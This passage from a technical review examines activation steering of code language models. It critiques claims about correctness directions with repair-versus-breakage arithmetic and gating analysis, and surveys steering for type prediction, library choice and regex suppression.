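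### A comparison with random vectors

A fairer test would use many random vectors of the same length at the same layer. Miglani and colleagues ran one in September 2026 on DiffuCoder-7B, a diffusion language model. Such a model starts with a row of masked positions and fills them in over several passes instead of writing from left to right, so much of the program can still change while steering acts. Their direction was the mean difference between passing and failing attempts. On tasks with both kinds of attempt, this direction gave a passing attempt a higher score than a failing one 84% of the time, about as often as the model's own confidence did.

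On MBPP+ tasks, pass@1 was 43.3% without steering and averaged 42.9% with steering in ten random directions. Steering toward "passing" lowered it to 38.8%, and steering toward "failing" lowered it to 29.8%. A follow-up experiment with 30 tasks measured how many programs compiled as well as how many passed. It also tested steering only at positions that were still masked, in case steering was disturbing tokens that the model had already settled.

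| Steering | Programs that pass | Programs that compile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 26 |
| Toward passing, all positions | 14 | 24 |
| Toward failing, all positions | 5 | 16 |
| Toward passing, masked positions only | 15 | 25 |
| Toward failing, masked positions only | 10 | 21 |
| Random direction, all positions | 15 | 22 |
| Opposite of the random direction, all positions | 14 | 24 |
| Random direction, masked positions only | 16 | 25 |

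A difference of one task out of 30 is too small to count as an effect, especially since repeated runs without steering had given different pass counts in an earlier experiment. The fall from 15 to 5 after pushing against the direction is much larger, and a random push of the same size does hardly any harm, so the direction does have a special connection with working code. The harm isn't only bad syntax, because the share of compiling programs that pass also fell, from 15 of 26 to 5 of 16. Adding the direction, however, doesn't repair failing code.

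Miglani and colleagues also trained a steering vector, starting from the correctness direction and adjusting it to make the tokens of eight reference solutions more likely. The trained vector ended up almost at right angles to the correctness direction. When they steered with it at all positions, only 5 programs passed and 9 compiled. Eight solutions are very few to learn from, so this result is stronger evidence about that training recipe than about trained vectors in general.

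### The positive result on Qwen

*Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, reports much better results. It estimates a correctness direction by contrasting correct with incorrect code in two instruction-trained models, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and adds the direction while they generate code for MBPP+. Pass@1 rose by up to 15.6% for the smaller model and 11.0% for the larger one. Subtracting the direction lowered pass@1 by up to 12.9% and 11.7%, respectively.

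It is unclear from the paper's abstract whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes. For a model that solves 60% of the 378 tasks, a gain of 15.6 points would be 59 more solved tasks, while a relative gain of 15.6% would be about 35. Pass@1 falls when steering breaks a working program, so the gain is net in either case, but the score doesn't show how many programs steering repaired and how many it broke. A gain of 10 points could come from 12 repairs and 2 breakages per 100 tasks, or from 30 repairs and 20 breakages.

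"As much as" also implies that the figures are the best of several settings. If the researchers chose the layer and strength using the same tasks they report, that choice could inflate the result. Suppose that steering has no real effect and flips 38 of the 378 outcomes at random, with each flip equally likely to fix or break a solution. The net change then has a standard deviation of about six tasks, or 1.6 points, and the best of 20 independent settings would show an average gain of about 3 points. Choosing settings this way is therefore unlikely to account for all of a gain this large.

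Qwen's gains are stronger evidence than its losses, though the abstract describes the two together as "bidirectional causal control". DiffuCoder also got worse when Miglani and colleagues pushed it toward failure, but it didn't get better when they pushed it the other way.

### Why the results may differ

The most likely reason for the gap between Gemma and Qwen is the choice of direction. Tahimic and Cheng took one feature from a ready-made dictionary, choosing it by comparing solved tasks with failed ones. A direction estimated by contrasting correct and incorrect code is more likely to capture properties of the code. But this can't fully explain the gap, because Miglani and colleagues also contrasted passing with failing code, tested on MBPP+ as well, and found no improvement. Their model generates text differently, though, so their result isn't directly comparable either.

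The rule for setting the strength probably matters too. Choosing the strength that repairs the most programs, with no penalty for breaking others, will tend to give a value that is too high for overall pass@1. Maximizing pass@1 directly would avoid this. Gemma might have done better at a lower strength, though perhaps only because steering would have repaired and broken fewer programs.

The models also fail in different ways. Gemma's base version solved 29.9% of its tasks, and many of the rest may have been too hard for it. Models that specialise in code probably have more near misses. Some of these could be trivial, such as a wrong function name or a stray sentence in the middle of the program, and steering toward clean, complete code might fix many of them. Instruction training alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, since it lowered the correction rate in Gemma. The tasks also differ,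 since MBPP+ contains only hand-checked tasks, while the full MBPP may include some that steering could not help a model solve.

Running both recipes on the same model, with the same tasks and random controls, would resolve most of this uncertainty. Until then, the Qwen result is promising but needs replication, and the other two results are a reason not to expect it everywhere.

### Can correctness be a single direction?

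The Qwen paper's central claim is stronger than its pass rates. It holds that correctness is "mediated by a one-dimensional subspace", meaning that a single number, the activation's position along one direction, controls whether the code comes out right. There is a good reason to doubt this. Consider the function

```python
def total(numbers):
    return sum(n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 0)
```

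Code that adds up the numbers for which `n % 2 == 0` is correct if the task is to add up the even numbers, but incorrect if the task is to add up the odd ones. In the second case, the repair is to replace `==` with `!=`. If a model has written `!=` for the first task, the repair is the reverse. A vector that always favoured `!=` would therefore repair the program for the odd numbers and break the correct one for the even numbers. Averaging over contrast pairs makes it even harder to find the repair in the vector, because opposite edits cancel out, leaving whatever the correct programs have in common.

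Miglani and colleagues make much the same point about their own failure. One program needs a different boundary condition, another lacks an update to a variable, and a third uses the wrong algorithm. All three are labeled "fail" but need different edits, so a single label may be too coarse to repair any of them.

Other work also gives evidence against a single correctness direction. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) cites earlier findings that correctness directions fitted on different tasks can be almost at right angles, and warns that a probe may be picking up the vocabulary or format of its data set. This fits the sharp drops that Ribeiro and colleagues found when they moved directions between benchmarks. On medical questions, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found several distinct directions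 that classified answers about equally well, so classification accuracy alone can't determine which direction to steer along. Projecting the steering vector onto three or five dimensions instead of one didn't help. Applying the same push to every question may be a bigger problem than using only one dimension.

It would be better to estimate a direction for repair itself, from the change in activations between a failed attempt and its successful correction. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) tried this with Qwen3-4B on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems, but the model repaired its own failures too rarely for a repair direction to be estimated. A linear probe could still predict from the prompt alone whether the model would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.842 after removing any linear effect of prompt length. There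 is no bug to detect before the first token, so the probe must be responding to something about the task and the model's chances of solving it.

The argument from different edits shows that a fixed vector can't contain the particular repair, but it doesn't have to, because later layers have access to the whole prompt and can respond to the same vector differently in different tasks. For example, a vector that strengthens attention to the tests would favour "==" where the tests check a sum of even numbers and "!=" where they check a sum of odd ones. Other useful vectors might steer the model toward completeness, such as handling an empty list, or toward effort, such as writing out a loop instead of taking a shortcut. The character-counting repair could be an example of steering toward effort.

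Shifts as general as these can still raise pass@1. A model like Codex-S can write some correct programs that it doesn't write on its first try, and a shift can make those programs come first. There is a little evidence that this happens. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates* (2025) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B toward code with fewer security holes and found that pass@1 on HumanEval also rose by 2.1%, although correctness wasn't the target. If that means percentage points, the gain is three or four tasks out of 164, which could easily be due to chance. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) also reports that steering attention heads improved both security and correctness.

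If this reply is right, "correctness direction" is a misleading name, because the added vector would be closer to an instruction to be careful. It could help with slips, but not with an algorithm the model doesn't know, and it should help less in a model that is already careful. Gains from attention to the tests should disappear when the prompt contains no tests, and gains from completeness should be mostly in programs that fail on a few unusual inputs. None of the three steering experiments sorted its repairs by whether the prompt contained tests or by how the program had failed.

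## Counting the programs repaired and the programs broken

Steering Gemma with a single feature repaired 4.04% of the failing programs and broke 14.66% of the passing ones. The effect on pass@1 depends on how many programs passed before steering, so the same two rates can raise a weak model's score and greatly lower a strong one's.

### The net change in pass@1

Let p be the share of tasks the model solves without steering. The correction rate c is the share of failing programs that pass after steering, and the corruption rate k is the share of passing programs that fail after it. Failing programs make up 1 − p of all tasks, so repairs add (1 − p)c to pass@1, while breakages subtract pk. The net change is

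Δ = (1 − p)c − pk

Steering breaks even when the two terms are equal, which happens at

p = c / (c + k)

If the model already solves a larger share of tasks than this, steering lowers pass@1.

Tahimic and Cheng report all three numbers the formula requires. At Gemma's pass rate of 29.9%, repairs add 2.83 points and breakages subtract 4.38, for a net loss of about 1.5 points. If the repair and breakage rates stayed the same, steering would break even at a pass rate of 21.6%. It would gain 2.2 points for a model that solves 10% of tasks and lose 12.8 points for one that solves 90%.

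The 90% figure is an extrapolation, because the rates would change in a stronger model. Such a model probably assigns a higher probability to each token it chooses, which would make its passing programs harder to break. But it also has nine passing programs for every failing one, so steering helps only if the correction rate is more than nine times the corruption rate. Gemini-2.5-Pro solved 91% of the Python problems in the tests by Bouchard and colleagues, so it would need a ratio of about ten.

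A correction rate alone is not enough to tell whether steering increases the number of working programs. The instruction-trained version of Gemma solved 38.4% of the tasks without steering, and steering repaired 2.93% of its failures. Steering would produce a net gain only if it broke less than 4.7% of the passing programs, about a third of the rate at which it broke them in the base model.

The balance also changes with steering strength, and sometimes improves as strength increases. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) counts corrections and disruptions in a medical triage task, where a model has to notice hazards in patients' messages. One steering method corrected 6 missed hazards and lost 6 that the model had caught, but at five times the strength it corrected 16 and lost 5. These counts include only cases with a real hazard, so any false alarms in safe cases would be additional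 errors. Still, the results are a reason to measure both rates at every strength.

### Is the loss larger than chance?

The 11 repairs and 17 breakages that fit Tahimic and Cheng's percentages are out of 388 tasks. The other 360 tasks had the same outcome both times and say nothing about whether steering helps or harms. If it did neither on balance, each of the 28 changed outcomes would be equally likely to be a repair or a breakage, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 17, in either direction, is

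2 × [C(28, 0) + C(28, 1) + … + C(28, 11)] / 2²⁸ ≈ 0.345

The net harm is not established either, because the p-value is so large. A 95% confidence interval for the change in pass@1 runs from a loss of about 4.2 points to a gain of about 1.1 points.

Tahimic and Cheng's p < 0.001 doesn't conflict with this. It comes from comparing the correction rate with zero, which only tests whether steering repairs any programs. The p-value would be just as small however many programs steering broke.

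Removing the control feature, which was unrelated to correctness, repaired an estimated 15 programs and broke an estimated 22. The ratio of repairs to breakages is 0.68, close to the 0.65 for steering toward correct code, so this rough comparison gives no evidence that the steering direction favours repairs.

### An alarm that nearly always rings

Tahimic and Cheng propose selective steering as a remedy, with a gate that turns steering on only when the model seems about to make an error. They did not test selective steering, but they did measure the detector they suggest as the gate. The detector reads a single SAE feature in layer 19 at the end of the prompt and flags the task if the feature is active enough.

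They report a precision of 0.703 (the share of flagged programs that really fail) and a recall of 0.985 (the share of failing programs that the detector flags). F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 0.821, which Tahimic and Cheng describe as reliable error detection. The counts that fit their figures look much less impressive:

| | Program fails | Program passes |
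|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 268 | 113 |
| Detector doesn't flag it | 4 | 3 |

The detector flags 97% of the correct programs as wrong. It leaves seven of the 388 programs unflagged, and four of those seven fail. A rule that called every program wrong would have a precision of 0.701, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.824, which is slightly better than the detector's F1. The AUROC of about 0.6 is a fairer summary, since always giving the same answer scores 0.5 on that measure. The feature contains a little information about whether a program is correct, but the chosen threshold discards almost all of it.

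F1 rises when more programs fail, even if the detector gets no better, which also explains an odd result about temperature. If a share q of programs fail, calling every program wrong has an F1 of 2q/(1 + q), which rises with q. Higher temperatures make a model choose unlikely tokens more often, so more programs fail. As Tahimic and Cheng raised the temperature from 0 to 1.4, the detector's F1 rose from 0.821 to 0.986, and they concluded that error detection stays intact or improves. But calling every program wrong also scores 0.986 once 97% of them fail. The instruction-trained model fails less often, which lowers F1. The detector scored 0.772 on that model's programs, compared with 0.762 for calling them all wrong.

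Tahimic and Cheng also conclude from F1 scores that the model represents errors as detectable anomalies but has no matching representation of correctness. They cite a second feature, meant to predict correct code, which has an F1 of only 0.504. But a high F1 is harder to reach for correct programs because most programs fail. Labeling every program correct would give an F1 of 0.460, which this feature beats by 0.044, while the error detector doesn't beat the equivalent baseline for errors. Both features have an AUROC of about 0.6, so there is little sign of the asymmetry.

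### How good a gate must be

Let t be the share of failing programs that a gate flags and f the share of passing programs that it flags. Steering now acts only on flagged programs. If the gate's choices are unrelated to how a program responds to steering, the net change becomes

Δ = (1 − p)ct − pkf

This is positive when

t / f > pk / ((1 − p)c)

A gate that flags at random has t = f. It scales the gain or loss in proportion to how often it fires, so it can never turn a loss into a gain. The table shows the required ratio at Gemma's correction and corruption rates, again assuming these rates stay fixed as the pass rate changes.

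| Pass rate without steering | Net change with no gate (points) | t/f needed for a gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +2.2 | 0.4 |
| 29.9% | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 50% | −5.3 | 3.6 |
| 70% | −9.1 | 8.5 |
| 90% | −12.8 | 33 |

The proposed detector has a ratio of 0.985/0.974, or about 1.01. With it as the gate, steering would still lose about 1.5 points.

The "correct-predicting" feature, which Tahimic and Cheng dismissed, would do better. Based on the counts that fit its precision and recall, it flags 96 of the 116 passing programs and 169 of the 272 failing ones. Steering only the programs it does not flag would affect 103 failing programs and 20 passing ones. That makes t = 0.379 and f = 0.172, a ratio of about 2.2, which is high enough for repairs to outnumber breakages. The expected result is 4.2 repairs and 2.9 breakages. The net gain is about one task in 388, or roughly 0.3 points, which is far too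 small to detect in an experiment of that size.

A perfect gate would raise pass@1 by only 2.8 points, because steering repaired 11 programs. A realistic gate would gain much less. The probe on Qwen3-4B predicted success from the prompt with an AUROC of 0.842. If its scores for passing and failing tasks followed bell curves of equal width, a gate of that quality with the best threshold would catch about 66% of failures and 15% of successes, for a gain of about 1.2 points at Gemma's rates. At a 90% pass rate, the same gate could reach a ratio of 33 only by leaving more than nine-tenths of the failures unsteered. To improve much on this, researchers need a steering direction that repairs more programs, not just a better gate.

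### Whether flagged programs respond differently

The assumption that a gate's choices are unrelated to how programs respond to steering could make the formula overestimate or underestimate the gate's usefulness. A gate that mostly detects hard tasks will flag failures that no steering can repair. The passing programs it flags may be the ones the model barely got right, which slight steering could easily break. Both effects would make the gate less useful than the formula predicts. A gate that mainly caught small mistakes, such as a wrong operator in an otherwise sound function, would be more useful than predicted.

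The closest evidence comes from medical questions. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* reports a correlation of −0.002 between a probe's confidence and the effect of steering on individual questions. Because steering can fix only wrong answers and break only right ones, the confidence of a probe that separates the two should correlate somewhat with the benefit. This probe separated them weakly, which may fully explain the near-zero correlation.

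In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe detected errors planted in a model's reasoning with an AUROC above 0.98, but it couldn't predict whether an error would reach the final answer. In code, a detector that reacts to an odd-looking line would similarly flag many programs that work. One of the interventions the probe triggered broke correct reasoning at nearly the same rate as it fixed wrong reasoning. Another, called branch-and-pick, gave a net gain in all five models tested, so the choice of repair matters as well as the detector.

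### Conditional steering outside code

Lee, Padhi and colleagues introduced conditional steering to control refusals in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024). A vector that makes a model refuse harmful requests also makes it refuse harmless ones, so they estimate a second vector, the condition vector, from prompts that do and don't belong to a category such as hate speech. They project the current activation onto the condition vector and measure the cosine similarity between the activation and its projection. If the similarity passes a threshold θ, they add the refusal vector at every later step.

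*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) makes the gate more selective. It builds on DSAS, a method that scales the steering strength by a probe's output instead of switching steering on or off. GAPS steers only those numbers in the activation whose current values look more typical of toxic text than of harmless text. In Gemma-3 4B, DSAS reduced toxic continuations from 6.52% to 3.52%, and GAPS reduced them to 0.48% within the same limit on lost ability. Toxicity is an easier target than correctness, though, because it is visible in the text itself.

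Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, aim a gate directly at errors. They train a probe w so that w · x estimates the model's error, and choose a threshold τ. If w · x is at or below τ, they leave the activation alone. Otherwise, they use

x' = x + ((τ − w · x) / ‖w‖²) w

This is the smallest push that brings the predicted error down to τ, so a larger predicted error gets a stronger push. They then try K thresholds on N held-out examples and accept one only if its gain in accuracy exceeds √(ln(2K/δ) / (2N)), where δ is the allowed risk of a false gain. If no threshold qualifies, they don't steer.

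Their experiments covered tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, where they found improvements without degradation. The safeguard would be hard to satisfy on code. With ten thresholds, their δ of 0.01, and the roughly 97 tasks that Tahimic and Cheng set aside for tuning, it would require a gain of about 20 points. Even with all 974 MBPP tasks, it would require about 6 points.

*Decodable but Not Corrected* first applied ungated steering to 300 medical questions, correcting 39 answers and damaging 63, a loss of 8 points. With a probe as the gate, the best versions brought the net change to about zero, but none produced a reliable gain. The probe was trained on the last token of complete answers, and when it ran on partial answers during generation, it predicted failure at 93% of tokens. Probes trained on finished programs could easily have the same problem.

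In the same study, replacing the fixed vector with a small neural network did raise accuracy by 2.8 points (of 1,273 answers, it corrected 140 and broke 104). Training penalised the network for changing activations that already led to correct answers, which works somewhat like a built-in gate.

A loss that shrinks toward zero doesn't prove that a gate works, because steering less often also reduces the damage. *VERS* (2026) controls for this in an experiment that steers reasoning models away from needless doubt to save tokens. Accuracy was 86.75% when a probe switched steering off where a useful check might be starting, and 87.75% when steering was switched off at random in blocks of the same length. The difference is only four answers out of 400, but the probe clearly showed no benefit over random switching. Gates do sometimes beat ungated steering in a fair comparison. *Do Probing and Steering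 Favor the Same Directions* (2026) steered three models to admit ignorance on factual questions. With equal harm elsewhere, gated steering raised the rate of these admissions on uncertain errors by 29, 25 and 17 points, compared with 25, 12 and 15 without a gate.

### Gated steering on code

In *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026) tested a gated method on Python tasks. They steered selected attention heads, which are the parallel parts of a layer's attention step. For each of these heads, they used pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to find a few directions along which the head's output drifts when a solution goes wrong. During generation, they measured how far each output had moved along these directions from its average in correct solutions. If the distance exceeded a threshold, they removed some or all of that movement and left the rest of the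 output unchanged.

They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found the directions using solutions to a separate set of programming problems. They also adapted two ungated methods to the same purpose. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) adds fixed vectors to selected attention heads, and Angular Steering rotates activations by a fixed angle. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

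| Method | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 56.1 | 56.2 |
| ITI | 57.3 | 54.8 |
| Angular Steering | 59.1 | 54.6 |
| Gated method | 60.4 | 57.4 |

On MBPP, the gated method gained 1.2 points while both ungated methods lost points, as expected if the gate protects working programs. But the gains are small. The 4.3-point gain on HumanEval is seven of the 164 tasks. If the method repaired 12 programs and broke 5, for example, the exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.14.

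The gate may also fire on many working programs even if it fires on few tokens. Li and colleagues set each threshold at a percentile of the distances seen in correct solutions, so some steps in correct programs will exceed it by design. If 1% of steps do, independently of one another, a correct program of 100 tokens has a 63% chance of triggering at least one correction in a given head. Most of these corrections may be harmless, but a low rate per token doesn't guarantee a low f.

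Steering with a graded push and no threshold has produced larger gains on hardware code. *CASS-RTL* (Akyash, Mashnoor and colleagues, 2026) steers models that write Verilog, a language for describing circuits. It pulls the outputs of selected heads toward their average in correct designs, so the push is weaker when an output is already close to that average. On the VerilogEval benchmark, pass@1 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model rose from 37.1% to 48.7%, compared with 44.8% for ITI. Even if steering broke nothing, that 11.6-point gain implies a correction rate of at least 18%, more than four times what Tahimic and Cheng achieved with Gemma. ITI's fixed vectors achieved about two-thirds of the gain, so most of it doesn't depend on adapting the push.

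The gated method for Python also changes the activations differently from the ungated methods, so its advantage may not come from the gate. To measure how much the threshold contributes, researchers could apply the same correction equally often at randomly chosen steps and count the programs repaired and the programs broken separately.

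## Steering narrower properties: types, languages, libraries and regular expressions

A correctness direction has to work for failing programs that need very different repairs. Steering has worked better on narrower properties, such as the type of a variable, the library a program uses, or whether a test contains a regular expression. In most of these cases the model can already write the desired code, and steering only has to make the model produce it.

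### Predicting types after a misleading edit

A type annotation states what kind of value a variable holds, such as a number or a piece of text. Python and TypeScript let programmers leave annotations out, and a separate tool, the type checker, reports any that conflict with the rest of the code. Airbnb, Dropbox and other companies have spent years adding annotations to old code by hand, so a model that filled them in reliably would save a lot of work. In this function, for example, the missing annotation is `float`:

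```python
def add_tax(price: ____, rate: float):
    return price * (1 + rate)
```

If `price` becomes `__tmp0` everywhere, the function still does the same thing and the answer is still `float`. But a model that relied on the variable's name may now get it wrong. Lucchetti and Guha (2025), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, show a real case in which renaming `config` to `__tmp0` made a model predict `Repository` instead of `dict`. They built steering vectors from such cases:

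1. They took code from GitHub that passes a type checker, hid one annotation at a time, and kept the cases where the model predicted it correctly.
2. They made random edits that leave the program's behaviour unchanged, such as renaming a function argument, renaming a type or deleting some other annotation.
3. They asked the model again after each edit and stopped at its first wrong answer. The original and the edited program then formed a contrast pair.
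4. They recorded the activation at the last token before the annotation, and took the mean difference (original minus edited) over hundreds of pairs, separately for each layer.
5. They added the resulting vectors while the model read edited versions of other programs, usually in five neighbouring layers.

The experiments used five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, CodeLlama-Instruct-7B, Llama-3.2-Instruct-3B and two sizes of StarCoderBase. Each test set had 100 tasks that the model got wrong without steering. When the edits could be of any kind, steering in the later middle layers corrected 50% to 60% of the TypeScript errors, depending on the model. When the edits only renamed types, it corrected up to 80%. These figures come from the layers that did best on the test tasks themselves, so they are probably a few points too high.

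An earlier version of the paper, Lucchetti and Guha (2024), covers only the StarCoderBase models but uses more test tasks, between about 300 and 1,800 per edit type for the smaller model. It also tests random vectors and applies vectors from one language to the other. The table shows the percentage of errors that each vector corrected in StarCoderBase-1B.

| Edits | Python errors: Python vector | TypeScript vector | Random vector | TypeScript errors: TypeScript vector | Python vector | Random vector |
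|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename variables | 24 | 24 | 17 | 29 | 20 | 26 |
| Rename types | 90 | 85 | 10 | 75 | 77 | 11 |
| Remove annotations | 48 | 38 | 20 | 41 | 36 | 31 |
| Rename types and variables | 56 | 38 | 13 | 49 | 55 | 9 |
| Rename types, remove annotations | 60 | 60 | 11 | 63 | 64 | 11 |
| Rename variables, remove annotations | 39 | 26 | 18 | 30 | 36 | 22 |
| All edits | 36 | 27 | 16 | 51 | 34 | 11 |

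The vectors transfer well between the languages. Averaged over the seven rows, the TypeScript vector corrected 43% of the Python errors, compared with 50% for the Python vector. The Python vector corrected 46% of the TypeScript errors, compared with 48% for the TypeScript vector.

Random vectors corrected 15% to 17% on average, which is high for vectors that carry no information. This is likely because the edits stop as soon as the model answers wrongly, so the right type is probably still a close second in many tasks. The computed vectors did far better than random ones after type renaming, but only three points better after variable renaming in TypeScript.

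### Does a working ability fail to activate?

Lucchetti and Guha argue that the models have learned a robust way to work out types, and that the errors occur when unusual-looking code fails to activate it. They also consider the explanation that the models never learned such a method and rely on surface cues such as names.

Their argument is plausible. If one fixed vector changes a wrong answer to `dict` in one program and to `float` in another, the difference must come from how the model processes the two programs. A vector that always pushed toward one common type wouldn't work, because no type is the answer to more than four of the 100 tasks in a test set.

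It is less clear that the vector activates an understanding of types. Lucchetti and Guha note that the original files were in the training data of most of the models, so a model may have remembered some of the annotations. The vector is the average difference between familiar files and altered copies of them, so adding it might just help the model recall the originals. Repeating the experiment on programs written after the models' training would settle the question.

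The differences between edits are also evidence against a robust ability to infer types. Renaming a variable removes the hint in its name but leaves all the evidence in how the function uses it. If steering activated an ability to infer types from use, it should correct the resulting errors well, yet in StarCoderBase-1B it corrected only 24% of them in Python, compared with 90% after type renaming. Perhaps renamed types cause a few typical mistakes, such as answering with a placeholder name, and the vector suppresses those. Such a vector would help with many types, and in both languages, without the model reasoning about types.

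Part of the gap may come from the scoring. An answer counts as right only if it matches the original annotation, but a vaguer type can also pass the type checker, such as `any` (which allows every value) or `dict` in place of a more specific `Config`. Across the 70 combinations of model, language and edit that Lucchetti and Guha compared, steering corrected fewer answers where more of the original "errors" had passed the type checker (a correlation of −0.69). Steering therefore seems better at fixing types that conflict with the code than at making vague types precise, though other differences between the edits could also produce this correlation.

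The results support a weaker claim than the paper's. In about half the cases, the model could still reach the right type after the edits, even though its answer was wrong. It is still unclear whether it reached that type by reasoning, from memory or from other surface cues.

### Examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning

If the models have an ability that they don't use, a better prompt might be enough to activate it. Lucchetti and Guha tried putting two edited programs with their correct types in the prompt, and this almost always corrected fewer errors than steering. But the comparison is biased toward steering, because the vectors came from hundreds of pairs and were judged by their best result, while the prompt contained only two examples. The models are also small, and some were not trained to follow instructions.

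The 2024 version compares steering with fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights by further training. Fine-tuning StarCoderBase-1B on Python programs with renamed types took one pass through the data to reach about the same accuracy as steering. This is a good result for steering, which only requires computing an average, but type renaming is also the edit on which steering works best.

In both versions, the model gets every test task wrong without steering, so the results measure only how often steering corrects errors. It is unknown how many correct annotations the same vectors would break.

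Even a net gain in correct type annotations wouldn't raise pass@1 much, because Python normally ignores annotations when it runs a program. They are useful because they let a type checker find other mistakes.

### Choosing a language or library

Models have strong default habits. If a prompt doesn't name a language, they usually write Python, and for work with arrays of numbers they usually pick the NumPy library. Rahman, Guha and Menon, in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026), tested whether steering can change these habits. They used five pairs of alternatives:

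- Python and C++
- PyTorch and TensorFlow, for machine learning
- NumPy and CuPy, which does similar work on graphics processors
- Matplotlib and Seaborn, for charts
- STL and Boost, for common C++ tools

For each pair of options, they used as the steering vector the mean difference in activations between prompts that ask for one option and prompts that ask for the other. They had ChatGPT write 100 prompts of each kind, plus 100 neutral prompts that mention neither option. For Python and C++, they instead used 162 existing programming tasks and made neutral versions by removing the function's first line. They used half of the prompts to choose the layer and the other half to measure the effect. They added the vector at every token during generation.

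With neutral prompts, steering substantially shifted all three models toward the chosen option. In CodeGemma-7B, it often determined the choice almost completely. The effect was also strong in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, though less so for rarer options, and weaker and less consistent in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering generally induced NumPy and Matplotlib more easily than Boost or CuPy. This makes sense if steering selects among a model's existing tendencies, since a vector can't supply missing knowledge of a library.

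A harder test used prompts that explicitly asked for the opposite option. Steering could often override these requests, especially toward common options such as PyTorch, TensorFlow, Python and NumPy, but it was less reliable toward Boost, Seaborn and CuPy. Steering can therefore change more than close choices. This is also a reliability hazard, because a vector installed to favour PyTorch could make the model use it even when the user needs TensorFlow.

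Rahman and colleagues didn't test whether the steered programs work. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, judged only which option each program used, and the researchers chose the layer that produced the most programs using the intended option. A program that imports CuPy and then crashes would count as a success. The researchers did look at output quality when they steered CodeGemma between Matplotlib and Seaborn at strengths from 1 to 4.5. Higher strengths gave more control, but beyond a moderate value the programs became repetitive or incomplete.

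They also don't compare steering with the obvious alternative of naming the wanted library in the prompt. Steering would be most useful if a model ignored such a request, as happened in an earlier case from industry.

### Sieve: suppressing regular expressions

In December 2024, Tilde Research published *Sieve*, a case study by Adam Karvonen, Dhruv Pai, Mason Wang and Ben Keigwin. It addressed a problem at Benchify, a company that used language models to write fuzz tests. These tests run a program on many automatically generated inputs. The models kept using regular expressions, which are compact patterns for matching text, such as `\d+` for a run of digits. Benchify had found that tests with ordinary text functions were much more likely to be free of false alarms, even if they covered fewer cases.

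Telling the model not to use regular expressions didn't solve the problem. Benchify's prompt already contained many other instructions, and when the company changed it to make the model follow this one, the model started to break others. Benchify also tried having a second model rewrite the answers, but gave up on that too.

The Sieve team trained sparse autoencoders on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layers 8, 10 and 12. The training took a billion tokens, mostly about Python, and about nine hours on an A100 graphics processor. They then found features that were active when the model used regular expressions. If d is such a feature's direction, with length 1, their steering rule amounts to

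x' = x − (x · d)d if the feature is active, and x' = x otherwise

With x = (2, 1, −1) and d = (0.6, 0, 0.8) from the earlier example, x' = (1.76, 1, −1.32), which has zero component along d. When the model is writing something unrelated, the feature should be inactive, so steering does nothing. An instruction in the prompt, by contrast, remains in the model's context at every token.

The team reported that this beat the alternatives they tried, including steering with directions from probes they had trained on labelled examples. Steering with probes might have come out ahead if those examples had been better.

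Readers soon suggested a simpler alternative, regenerating any code that contains a regular expression, since these are easy to detect in the finished text. Karvonen called this a strong baseline that the team hadn't considered, and expected it to do well. He added that the model would have to rewrite a whole block rather than one line, because by the time a regular expression appears, the model may have skipped the imports or variables that another solution needs.

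Another suggestion was to go back about 100 tokens whenever a regular expression appears, insert a comment telling the model not to use one, and continue. Pai replied that regenerating the code would still take a lot of compute and that it is hard to find a useful place for the comment. Repeating the instruction just before the model started writing hadn't helped, though he called that evidence very circumstantial.

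The more rules the code must satisfy, the more times a model must regenerate it. If a model breaks one rule in 10% of its attempts, it needs 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 attempts on average to produce an acceptable program. With 20 such independent rules, it needs 1/0.9²⁰ ≈ 8.2 attempts. Steering that cut each failure rate to 1% would reduce this to 1.2. But Benchify seems to have had trouble with only one rule, so regenerating would probably have taken few enough attempts to be practical. The company never put the steering into production because it was prioritizing other parts of its software.

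Sieve is also weak evidence for SAE steering in general. *AxBench* (2025), published a month later, found SAE features relatively ineffective for steering. Arad and colleagues' feature selection then closed most of the gap with other steering methods, and *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) also argues that the original comparison underestimated SAEs. AxBench mostly measures whether steering can make a concept appear in the text. Suppressing a concept only where it occurs may be easier, because it leaves the rest of the text alone.

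### Which ordinary bugs are similar

Types, libraries and regular expressions are good targets for steering for three reasons. The choice shows up in a few recognisable tokens, though the model may make the choice earlier, as Karvonen pointed out. Researchers can easily label examples with a type checker, a text search or another model. The model also already writes the wanted alternative some of the time.

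With libraries and regular expressions, the desired change is also the same in every program. Type prediction is more encouraging for correctness steering, because a single vector helps even though the right answer differs between programs. But the model had solved these type prediction tasks before the edits, whereas Gemma had failed the programming tasks it was steered on in Tahimic and Cheng's experiment.

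The table applies these criteria to some common Python mistakes. Its entries are predictions, since none of these three projects tried to steer a model away from such bugs.

| Mistake | Repair | Good target for a fixed vector? |
|---|---|---|
| An empty list as a default argument, which Python shares between calls | Use `None` and create the list inside the function | Yes |
| Comparing two numbers with `is` instead of `==` | Use `==` | Yes |
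| Calling a function that a library has since removed | Call its replacement | Yes, if the model knows the replacement |
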